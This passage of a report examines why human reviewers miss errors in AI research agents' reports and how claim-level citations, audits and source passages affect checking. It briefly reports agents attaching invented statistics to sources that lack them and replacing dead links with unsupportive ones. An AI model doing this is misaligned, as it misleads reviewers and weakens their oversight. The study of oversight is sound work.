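The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of wrong figures and falsely rejects 16% of correct ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A reviewer who is more reluctant to reject figures might catch 50% and falsely reject 2%, which gives the same sensitivity but a criterion of 1. In the example report, with its 57 correct figures and three wrong ones, the first reviewer would make between nine and ten mistakes on average and the second fewer than three. Reluctance is therefore not simply carelessness, because it reduces the total number of mistakes when errors are rare. However, more of the remaining mistakes are wrong figures that reach the client.

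The evidence for a shift in criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large) but had no clear effect on sensitivity (0.13). In most of the experiments, between 2% and 5% of the images in the rare condition contained a target, so the example report's 5% error rate is at the top of that range. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to find larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

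Mind wandering may be a large part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search 1,420 screens each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, people reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In an analysis that accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets added little to the predictions.

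Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because some of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well and two decades of other work point to a direct effect of rarity. They also asked people about mind wandering rather than inducing it, so a lack of effort could have caused both the wandering and the misses. Response time may be a poor measure of diligence, since people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer when there was no T to find.

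Time does matter if people spend it searching. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tested 141 students and found that those who searched longer before answering "no target" did much better with rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). But earlier researchers had tried forcing people to answer more slowly, without success. Peltier and Becker also count searching in pairs as a failure, whereas Kunar and colleagues list double reading, in which two people search the same image, among the remedies that work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known errors to keep people alert did no better than having two people screen each case.

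Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation instead. They showed volunteers without medical training 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, a made-up figure. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a later experiment, volunteers missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms.

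### Whether better agents make errors harder to catch

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, concludes from this research that as a system makes fewer errors, people miss a larger share of them, and checking can become more expensive. The paper cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

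This claim is about the chance of missing each remaining error, and it doesn't mean that better agents lead to worse reports. In Wolfe's experiment, when targets became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose about fourfold. If reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 35 errors in a set of 1,000 figures if 500 were wrong, but only three if ten were wrong. The total number of missed errors can still grow if better agents lead people to produce more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, and harmful approvals rise by half.

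As the error rate falls, the reviewer finds fewer errors in the same amount of time. With 5% of figures wrong, a reviewer has to look up about 20 to find one error, which takes about seven minutes at 20 seconds each. With 1% wrong, it takes about 33 minutes. A run of correct figures also becomes more likely. If the reviewer looks up ten of the example report's 60 figures at random, there is a 57% chance that all ten are correct. If the agent had made only one error, the chance would be 83%. Ten correct figures are weak evidence about the other 50, even though they feel like a good reason to stop.

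That much is arithmetic, but it is less certain that reviewers of reports also become more reluctant to call a figure wrong, partly because this effect can depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They also describe tasks, such as comparing unfamiliar faces or spotting road hazards, in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broadened what they counted as a target. A reviewer who did the same might begin to query harmless rounding.

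Reviewers rarely hear afterwards which figures were wrong, which suggests that the effect is weaker for them than in the laboratory. But looking up a figure also gives feedback, since the reviewer sees from each match that another figure was correct. A reviewer who checks carefully may therefore learn to expect no errors, though this is a guess, because the meta-analysis covers only visual search. Feedback isn't essential to the effect in visual search, since Dewis and colleagues gave none and still found that people missed more of the rare targets.

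Reading differs from visual search, and readers miss many errors even when errors are common. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, people found 54% of about 100 errors in two texts totaling roughly 1,500 words. The detection rate ranged from 71% for sentence structure to 33% for spelling. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, participants missed 39% of the errors in unmarked passages, but when marks showed them where to look, they failed to correct only 7%.

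A report on company filings is harder to check because rereading a sentence can reveal a spelling error but not a wrong revenue figure. The reviewer has to decide to open another filing, and the rarity of errors probably matters most for that decision. The task in *Human Error*, a study of job insecurity, is closer to this kind of checking, because participants compared details such as numbers on customer orders and billing receipts. But half of the orders contained an error, so the results can't show what happens when one figure in 20 is wrong. We can reasonably expect a more accurate agent to make reviewers less likely to catch any given error, but we can't estimate how much less likely from visual search studies.

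### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence. It can be hard to distinguish from not looking, since the reviewer approves the figure in both cases. The best test is whether people judge the same evidence less well when they also have the machine's opinion. One result suggests they do. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who also had an AI-written explanation relied on the answers more and were worse at spotting wrong ones.

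Experts miss errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teaching. Experts said how far they agreed with the system's ratings, which included planted errors. They detected 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. About a quarter of the ratings were wrong, so the experts can't have missed errors mainly because they were rare.

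The experts seem to have sensed more problems than they flagged. When given one planted error and one correct rating, they agreed less with the error 77% of the time. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But the low revision rate isn't in itself a sign of deference, because keeping your own rating is the right response to a bad suggestion. Teaching quality is also a matter of judgement, so experts may reasonably doubt themselves. A reviewer who opens Castell's filing sees a definite figure, $388 million, which should be easier to stand by if the agent reports something else.

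In the FYI study, the automatic check was right in 12 of 29 verdicts on misleading claims, and the participants were right in 15. They may have copied its mistakes or found the same claims difficult. The study had no group without the AI check, so it can't separate the two explanations. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues acknowledge the concern about automation bias but also saw plenty of independence. Thirteen of the 22 participants used the AI for a first opinion and made the decision themselves, and one abandoned the automatic check after a single wrong verdict.

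Some people deferred because they had no good alternative. One participant found building charts too demanding and relied on AI tools instead, and Nguyen-Truong and colleagues note that such people ended up depending on tools they trusted less. Others compared one AI tool's answer with another's without going back to the data. A reviewer who doesn't know where to look in a company's accounts is in a similar position, and showing them the right table cell would help more than warning them not to trust the agent.

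Attitudes probably matter too. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results (plausible range 8 to 54) of people who saw no use for it. The survey measured stated trust, not behaviour. Someone who commissions a report from an agent is likely to be in the first group, and may not be the best person to approve it.

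### Fatigue

Fatigue is the least well supported of the four causes, at least for checking reports. Psychologists have long studied the *vigilance decrement*, in which people detect less the longer they keep at a monotonous task. In Peltier and Becker's vigilance test, which is typical, students watched letters appear one at a time for about 15 minutes and pressed a button whenever an X followed an A. Each letter appeared for less than half a second. On average, students did slightly better in the last quarter than in the first, so the test showed no overall decrement. Students whose performance held up best also tended to do better in the search for rare targets, though the correlation was modest (0.29).

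Reports differ from such tests in ways that could make fatigue matter less. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas people who screen medical images can look for as long as they like. A figure in a report also stays on the page, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back to it. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read mammograms, perhaps because finding a cancer matters so much to them. That reason would apply less to reports, since few people care as much about a figure such as a freight-industry headcount.

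The experiments also start with rested people and measure how far they decline during the task, whereas the reviewer of the example report has worked all day before spending only ten minutes on it. Poor sleep, a day of meetings and the boredom of the task may each affect checking differently, and a vigilance test measures only the effect of boredom.

Most experiments on report formats use rested volunteers for about 15 to 60 minutes, so claims about what helps a tired reviewer are partly extrapolation. An FYI session, for example, lasted about an hour, half of which was training, questionnaires and an interview. Tiredness seems likely to lower detection rates more for formats that take more effort to use. Building a chart to test a claim takes more planning than comparing a number with the table cell beside it. If a demanding format only narrowly beats a simple one among rested volunteers,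 the simple one is therefore probably safer for a tired reviewer. The laboratory ranking would still hold if tiredness lowered detection rates by the same amount for every format.

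## Claim-level citations and how often they hold

Most research agents already attach citations to what they write. A citation saves more checking time the more precisely it locates the evidence. It also has to be correct, and audits show that many aren't.

### Five levels of citation

A citation for Castell Freight's revenue of $412 million could take any of these forms:

| Level | What the report shows | What the reviewer still has to do |
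|---|---|---|
| Bibliography | A list of 40 filings at the end | Choose a filing, then find the number in it |
| Paragraph | Nine filings after a paragraph on freight companies | Choose among the nine, then find the number |
| Sentence | Two filings after a sentence with two figures | Work out which filing goes with which figure |
| Claim | Castell's filing, directly after "$412 million" | Find the number in the filing |
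| Claim and location | Castell's filing, page 48, income statement, row "Revenue", column "2024" | Compare one table cell with the sentence |

A sentence-level citation can hide which source supports which figure. Suppose the report said, "Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $412 million, and it carried 60% of Orland Packaging's shipments," with two markers at the end linking to Castell's filing and Orland's. Either company could have published the 60%, so the reviewer may have to search both filings for it. If the revenue figure is wrong, a reviewer who finds the 60% in the first filing and moves on will miss the error. An automated checker that judges whole sentences can at most return "partly supported", which doesn't identify the wrong figure.

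A *claim-level citation* is a reference attached to one checkable statement. Here, the marker for Castell's filing would come right after "$412 million" and the marker for the other filing right after "60%". The reviewer still has to find each number in a document that may run to 200 pages, unless the citation also records the page, table, row and column. For Castell, that record would show the number came from the 2024 column, so a reviewer could spot the error without opening the filing. This works only if software saves the location when the agent reads the cell, because a language model writing the location from memory could just as easily write "2025".

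Auditors also have to decide which sentences a citation marker covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) treats a marker as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, because agents often put one reference after several related claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) applies it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. Under that rule, only half of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had citations, partly because the model tended to put citations at the end of the answer. A marker after every claim would remove this ambiguity for auditors and readers.

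### Citation precision and recall

Auditors often score citations with two measures that, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for AI-written text with citations:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their own citations fully support / all claims that need a citation

Precision is the chance that a citation picked at random supports its claim. Recall is the chance that a claim picked at random has the support it needs. The following five claims, which include two of the errors from the example report and two claims about another invented company, Halden Foods, show how they differ:

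| Claim | Cited filing | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt Lines employed 5,200 people | Brandt Lines | Yes |
| Halden Foods' revenue rose 6% | Halden Foods | Yes |
| Castell Freight's revenue was $412 million | Castell Freight | No, it gives $388 million |
| Orland Packaging kept 94% of its customers | None | – |
| Halden Foods employed 1,900 people | Orland Packaging | No, but Halden's own filing does |

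Two of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 50%. Two of the five claims have the support they need, so citation recall is 40%. The report's accuracy is higher, at 60%, because Halden's headcount is correct even though its reference is wrong.

An agent can cite the wrong source for a correct claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that put the efficacy of a vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial, but its reference led to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, so a reviewer who followed the link might well reject the figure.

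Either measure is easy to improve on its own. If the agent deleted its two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but the report would be no better. If it cited all 40 filings after each of the five claims, recall would rise to 60%, because the sources for Halden's headcount would include Halden's filing. Precision would fall to three in 200, or 1.5%, and the reviewer would again have to search 40 filings.

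### What the audits count

Published audits report percentages that look comparable but often count different things. The same five claims would score between 40% and 100%, depending on the measure:

| What the auditor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Citations that open a real document | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Citations to a document about the right company | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Citations that support their claim (precision) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
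| Claims that their own citations support (recall) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Claims that any cited document supports | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic exist. They call an address hallucinated if it doesn't open and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, has no copy from any date. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed, and they call the address stale. The share of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Between 5% and 18% of addresses were either hallucinated or stale. The split is approximate because the archive is incomplete.

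Those models are old, and newer ones seem to invent fewer addresses. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to tests of newer models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found that 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were hallucinated. In Jeong's audit of GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, 0.7% of 4,863 references to papers and clinical trials did not exist.

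Access to search probably explains much of this. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers without searching. Software matched 78% of the references to a real publication when the model used little reasoning, and 85% when it used more. Some of the unmatched references may also be real.

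Dead links are also easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and let them correct their answers, the share of links the tool confirmed as dead fell below 1%. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. A reader who finds a dead link knows something is wrong. If the agent replaces it with a working link, the reader loses that warning, even if the new page doesn't support the claim.

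**Whether the source supports the claim.** Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested 14 models on research questions. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. For the 11 proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations supported the claim. For the three open models, OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large, 24% to 51% did.

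Onweller and colleagues call this last score factual accuracy, but it is closer to citation precision. A pair fails if the page contradicts the claim, if the page doesn't contain the fact, or if the AI judge is uncertain, so a true claim can fail. The score may also be lower because each marker counts as covering all the uncited sentences before it, when the agent may have meant it only for the last one. Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

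The team also tested two of the models with different caps on the number of tool calls (searches and page visits). As the cap rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%. Results for links and relevance barely changed. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. That is plausible, but an agent that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder for a single page to support.

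The example report would fall in the middle of this range, since opening 40 filings takes at least 40 calls. If citations supported 60% of its 60 figures, roughly the rate Opus 4.6 achieved with a cap of 50 to 100 calls, the reviewer would find 24 failed citations, at most three of them attached to wrong figures. A failed citation is therefore a reason to check the figure further, but not enough on its own to reject it.

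For *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. For each answer, they recorded whether each statement cites each source and whether that source supports it. *Citation accuracy*, a form of precision, is the share of citations in which the source supports the statement. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are accurate (57%), and the answer cites four of the ten supporting pairs (40%).

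The paper states that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%. Among the deep research modes, which search at length and write long reports, GPT-5 scored highest at 79%, followed by YouChat (72%), Copilot (62%), Perplexity (58%) and Gemini (50% in the results table, but 40% in the text). GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored 31%, which is below the stated range.

A separate measure, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Some of these results need confirming, because the table lists exactly 87.5% for three different measures of GPT-5's reports and 12.5% for a fourth, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The AI judge's decisions about support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. More than half of the questions were about public controversies, such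 as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, so the results may not apply to a report full of revenue and headcount figures.

Many citations support only part of a claim, and whether these count as passes can matter more than which model the auditors tested. In Jeong's audit, an AI judge found that 37% of the references that existed fully supported their claims, 47% partly supported them and 16% did not support them. Either 37% or 84% would be a fair figure to report, depending on whether partial support counts. A second AI judge found that only 11% gave no support, and people without medical training who checked a sample also flagged fewer references than the first judge did.

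In their audit, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer clinical questions with an exact quotation for each claim. The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 5, whose quotations supported 98% of its claims at least in part but only 37% in full. In one case, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy and quoted a sentence that recommends aspirin without giving a week. Quotations fully supported 76% of claims for GPT-5.4 and 74% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a compiled report, the unsupported part could easily be the number or the year, so a reviewer checking figures should count partial support as a failure.

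*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* checked every claim in an answer against the citation right after it, then the answer's other citations, and finally pages that the agent had found but not cited. The nearest citation supported only 30% to 46% of claims. Most of the others had support elsewhere, but at least 15% to 20% of all claims had none in any of these places, and an AI judge rated those as the least factual. Between 14% and 53% of the claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the answer never cited, so no reader could trace them.

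None of these audits covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the newer models that misattributed the figures discussed earlier, and none separates figures from other kinds of statement. But their results all indicate that working links have become a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim.

### How citations decay between agents

When several agents share the work, a citation can get lost or detached at every handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such losses in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, *searchers* condense web pages, *researchers* turn the results into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* directs the work and assembles the final report.

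Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material that the agent itself had received, and not with the original web pages. An agent that faithfully repeats another's mistake therefore passes. The method sorts failures into four types, shown here with cases that could arise in the example report:

| Error | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its inputs don't support | No note mentions customer retention at Orland, but the report gives 94% |
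| Uncited input reliance | Relied on a note that had no citation | A note gives Brandt's headcount without naming a filing, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | Left out all the citations | The note cites Brandt's filing, but the report doesn't |
| Insufficient citations | Kept only some of the citations it needed | A total draws on nine filings, but the report cites two |

An AI judge runs the tests in this order and stops at the first failure. It first extracts every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. The judge then discards the passages without citations and tests whether the rest are enough. Finally, it keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites, and tests again. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdicts matched the human annotators' 76% of the time.

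Most agents that handled one document at a time made few errors. The share of faulty output rose sharply when an agent had to combine documents:

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
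| Write chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

TrajectoryKit's summaries were much worse than MS-Agent's on the same task, which Hirsch and colleagues attribute to TrajectoryKit's smaller model. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that doesn't contain it, which is the kind of error a reviewer of figures most needs to catch. Yet TrajectoryKit did about as well as MS-Agent on a benchmark of general report quality.

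The team traced each unsupported sentence in the finished reports back through the agents to find where the error arose. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors arose at the orchestrator, even though it made proportionally fewer mistakes than the researcher agents. The share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. The tracing may overstate the orchestrator's role, because it starts with the last agent and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher agent invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the tracing would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

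Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q separately. In one, the orchestrator received passages extracted from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, it received an extra instruction not to use information without citations. Each fix raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, without lowering the quality of the reports. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracted passages and to 91% with the instruction. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard error of each score (three to four points), so they may be partly due to chance. Both fixes still take little enough effort to be worth trying.

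The study excludes figures in tables, which is a serious gap for reports like the example. Still, it suggests that designers should make sure the original wording and its reference reach the agent that writes the final text, because a reviewer can't restore a citation that was lost in an earlier handover.

### Auditability as a design requirement

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that developers should design research agents so that a reader can check each claim, and should measure whether they have succeeded. Generating a report has become cheap, so the time people need to check it now limits how much use they can make of it. The paper calls an agent auditable if independent reviewers can check its claims with much less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, the cited sources and a record that links the two. It proposes four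 measures:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, which is citation precision under another name.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

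The last two measure things that precision and recall don't. If a company restates last year's revenue, two of its filings will give different numbers for the same year. A report could cite either filing and score perfectly on precision without telling the reader that they disagree. Audit effort matters because two reports with equally accurate citations can take very different amounts of time to check. For the example report, the reviewer has time for an audit effort of only ten seconds.

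Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent build a graph as it works, with links that record which sources support or contradict each claim and how strongly. They argue that better models won't make the graph unnecessary, because readers need to know where a claim came from even when it is right. To the objections that graphs take too many resources and that checking slows the agent down, they reply that finding errors afterwards takes more time and resources. The first argument is convincing, but the second depends on how many errors the checks would catch, and they test no system that could show this.

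Its definition of auditability is also hard to apply, because it doesn't specify whose effort to compare the reviewer's with. An hour spent checking 60 figures is short compared with the days an analyst would need to compile them, but long compared with the 20 minutes an agent would need. The time the reviewer has is a more useful standard. The paper also suggests estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim, but that would give a citation of a 200-page filing the same score as a citation of one cell in it.

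A more basic worry is that citations make a report seem more credible even if nobody checks them. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers often take a citation as proof, and few readers open references. Jeong hypothesizes that a reference to a real but irrelevant paper does more harm than an invented one, because the working link inspires trust. In the audit by Venkit and colleagues, YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but never cited two-thirds of them in the text, so the list looked thorough even though most of its sources weren't tied to any claim a reader could check.

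Agents that cite more don't cite better either. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 46 web addresses per question and 8.5% of them failed to open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed. Onweller and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models cited the most and tended to have less support for their claims than Anthropic's. The companies' products differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show that asking one agent for fewer citations would make the remaining ones more accurate.

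This objection also applies to claim-level citations, which would put 60 markers in the example report where a paragraph-level system might put ten. If the reviewer opened none of them, the report would look better documented without being any safer. The markers are useful only if they make checking quick enough that the reviewer checks more claims, or if software tests them before the report arrives. Requiring each citation to give a location helps with both, because a reference to one cell is quick to check and easy to prove wrong.

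The three errors in the example report show how important that location is. For Castell's revenue, it would point straight to the 2024 column.

An honest agent would have no source to cite for Orland's 94% retention rate, and the missing citation would stand out among 59 figures that have one. But the agent may cite Orland's filing anyway, and the reviewer would then have to search the filing for a rate that isn't there. If the agent had to name a page and a cell, the reviewer could look there and see that the cell doesn't contain the rate.

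No single filing supports the total of 48,300 freight employees, so a checker that tests one citation at a time, as Onweller and colleagues do, could reject all nine citations even if the agent had added correctly. The citation for this total would have to list each headcount the agent added and the filing it came from, so that the reviewer could see that Brandt Lines' filing appears twice.

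## Source passages and links to the exact place

When a citation names a page, row and column, the reviewer still has to open the filing and find the place. A report can avoid this by showing the *source passage*, meaning the supporting sentences or table cells, beside the figure. Some tools instead open the document at the right page with the passage highlighted. This takes a click, but it lets the reviewer see the passage in context.

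People seem to use evidence that is already in front of them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants had the evidence on the same screen as the task and reported using it in their decisions, whether or not it came with an AI-written explanation. In earlier studies cited in the paper, AI systems offered links to sources instead, and only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. Showing passages on the same screen also makes it more important to choose them well, because a misleading passage does more harm when more people read it.

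### How software finds a passage

The simplest method is to save the passage when the agent takes a number from it. If software copies the cell by its position in the document, such as the 2024 column cell for Castell Freight's revenue of $412 million, the reviewer sees the cell the agent used, even if it chose the wrong one. If the language model types out the quotation, it can alter a word or leave out the part that matters. Accurate quotations can also be inadequate, as many of Claude Opus 5's were in the clinical audit by Zhang and colleagues.

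If the agent saved no passages, software has to look for one after the model has answered. A common method is BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank text by keywords. A paragraph scores higher the more of the query's words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long paragraphs lose points because they are more likely to contain the query's words by chance. The SCILIRE system built by Bölücü and colleagues uses BM25 to choose the three paragraphs it shows, and also shows the tables and figures it has extracted from the PDF.

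BM25 handles misattributed figures poorly. Designers often build the query from the answer they want to check, such as "Castell Freight revenue 2025 $412 million". Few paragraphs contain "412", so BM25 gives it a lot of weight and will probably rank the passage where the agent went wrong near the top. Leaving the number out of the query would give a sentence such as "revenue fell to $388 million" a better chance of ranking high. Keyword ranking also misses passages that use different words, for example if a filing has "turnover" where the report has "revenue".

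*Embeddings* reduce the vocabulary problem. They turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But a passage can resemble the question without containing enough to answer it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested this on five collections of 500 questions, each about a document such as a scientific paper or a legal contract. GPT-4o answered once from the whole document and once from only the sentences most similar to the question. When those sentences made up 10% of the document, the two answers agreed on 49% to 78% of the questions, depending on the collection. When GPT-4o named the sentences behind its answer instead, they agreed on 65% to 79%. Newer models may well do better.

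Lin and colleagues built BLIP, a system that searches a document for a small amount of text from which a model can reproduce its answer to a question. BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how similar they are to the question and answer. It adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the model gives the same answer from those blocks alone, then deletes sentences for as long as the answer stays the same. With the recommended settings, the remaining text averages 3% to 11% of the document, and finding it costs 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question did.

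A passage can lead the model to an answer without supporting it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a scientific article came out. One passage that produces the right year comes from the article's reference list and describes a different work. Lin and colleagues leave it to people to tell such passages from those that support the answer. They also acknowledge that no passage can support a wrong answer, but BLIP will still return one. For Castell, it would return a small part of the filing that makes the model repeat its mistake. It might even leave out the line with the years, if the model can still produce $412 million without it.

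Models can struggle to identify which cells in a table support an answer. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving open models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asking for the supporting cells. The main results cover four small models of about four billion parameters each. When tables were written as plain text in Markdown, the models scored 72% on average for finding the right row but only 30% for the right column. With pictures of the tables, the scores were 61% and 44%. With JSON, a format that stores a table as nested text, the models found the right cells less than 1% of the time.

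In an income statement, the rows are usually measures and the columns are years. A model that finds rows better than columns will therefore tend to point to the right measure in the wrong year, which is the Castell error. Much larger models probably make fewer of these errors, but designers should still score rows and columns separately, as *TraceBack* (2026) does, because a single score for cells would hide the problem.

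### Passages, whole documents and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, the research agency behind SCILIRE, measured how well people judge AI-generated answers with different kinds of support. They recruited 162 US adults online and showed each of them 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals, covering details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the team had asked a language model for plausible but incorrect versions. For an article about the capercaillie, a bird in Scotland, the correct answer was that leaving out food for predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The false version was that breeding success had risen by 35%.

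Three groups of 54 participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could search and scroll through the whole article as a PDF. Another saw only the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked closest to the answer. The third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| | Whole PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
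| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Estimated detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Estimated false rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, and all were about equally confident. The groups differed greatly in how many answers they accepted. Since 70% of the answers were correct, a perfect reviewer would have accepted 70%.

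Irons and colleagues plot the accuracy on wrong answers in a chart without giving the values, but the averages are enough to estimate them. Let *H* be the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate. People are accurate when they accept one of the 70% of answers that are correct or reject one of the 30% that are wrong. They accept an answer either rightly or by missing an error. So

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × H

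acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × (1 − H)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes *F*, and adding them removes *H*:

H = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

F = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4

For the group with passages, *H* is (0.831 − 0.647 + 0.3) / 0.6, or 0.81, and *F* is 1 − (0.831 + 0.647 − 0.3) / 1.4, or 0.16. These are estimates because 30% was only the average share of wrong answers, and the team discarded some responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material. In the paper's tests, people with explanations did significantly worse on wrong answers than the other two groups. The tests don't show that passages beat the PDF, so the gap between 74% and 81% may be due to chance.

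Overall accuracy hides the difference because most of the answers were correct. The group with explanations missed more than half of the errors but made up for much of this by rarely rejecting a correct answer. Someone who accepted everything without reading would still have scored 70%. The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. If only 5% of figures were wrong, as in the example report, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of about 90% with PDFs, 84% with passages and 95% with explanations, even though reviewers with explanations would still miss more than half of the errors.

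Under signal detection theory, these estimates imply a similar sensitivity for all three groups (2.0 for PDFs, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations) but different criteria (0.3 for PDFs, 0.1 for passages and 1.2 for explanations). The explanations seem to have made people much more reluctant to reject an answer, and the passages may have made them slightly more willing.

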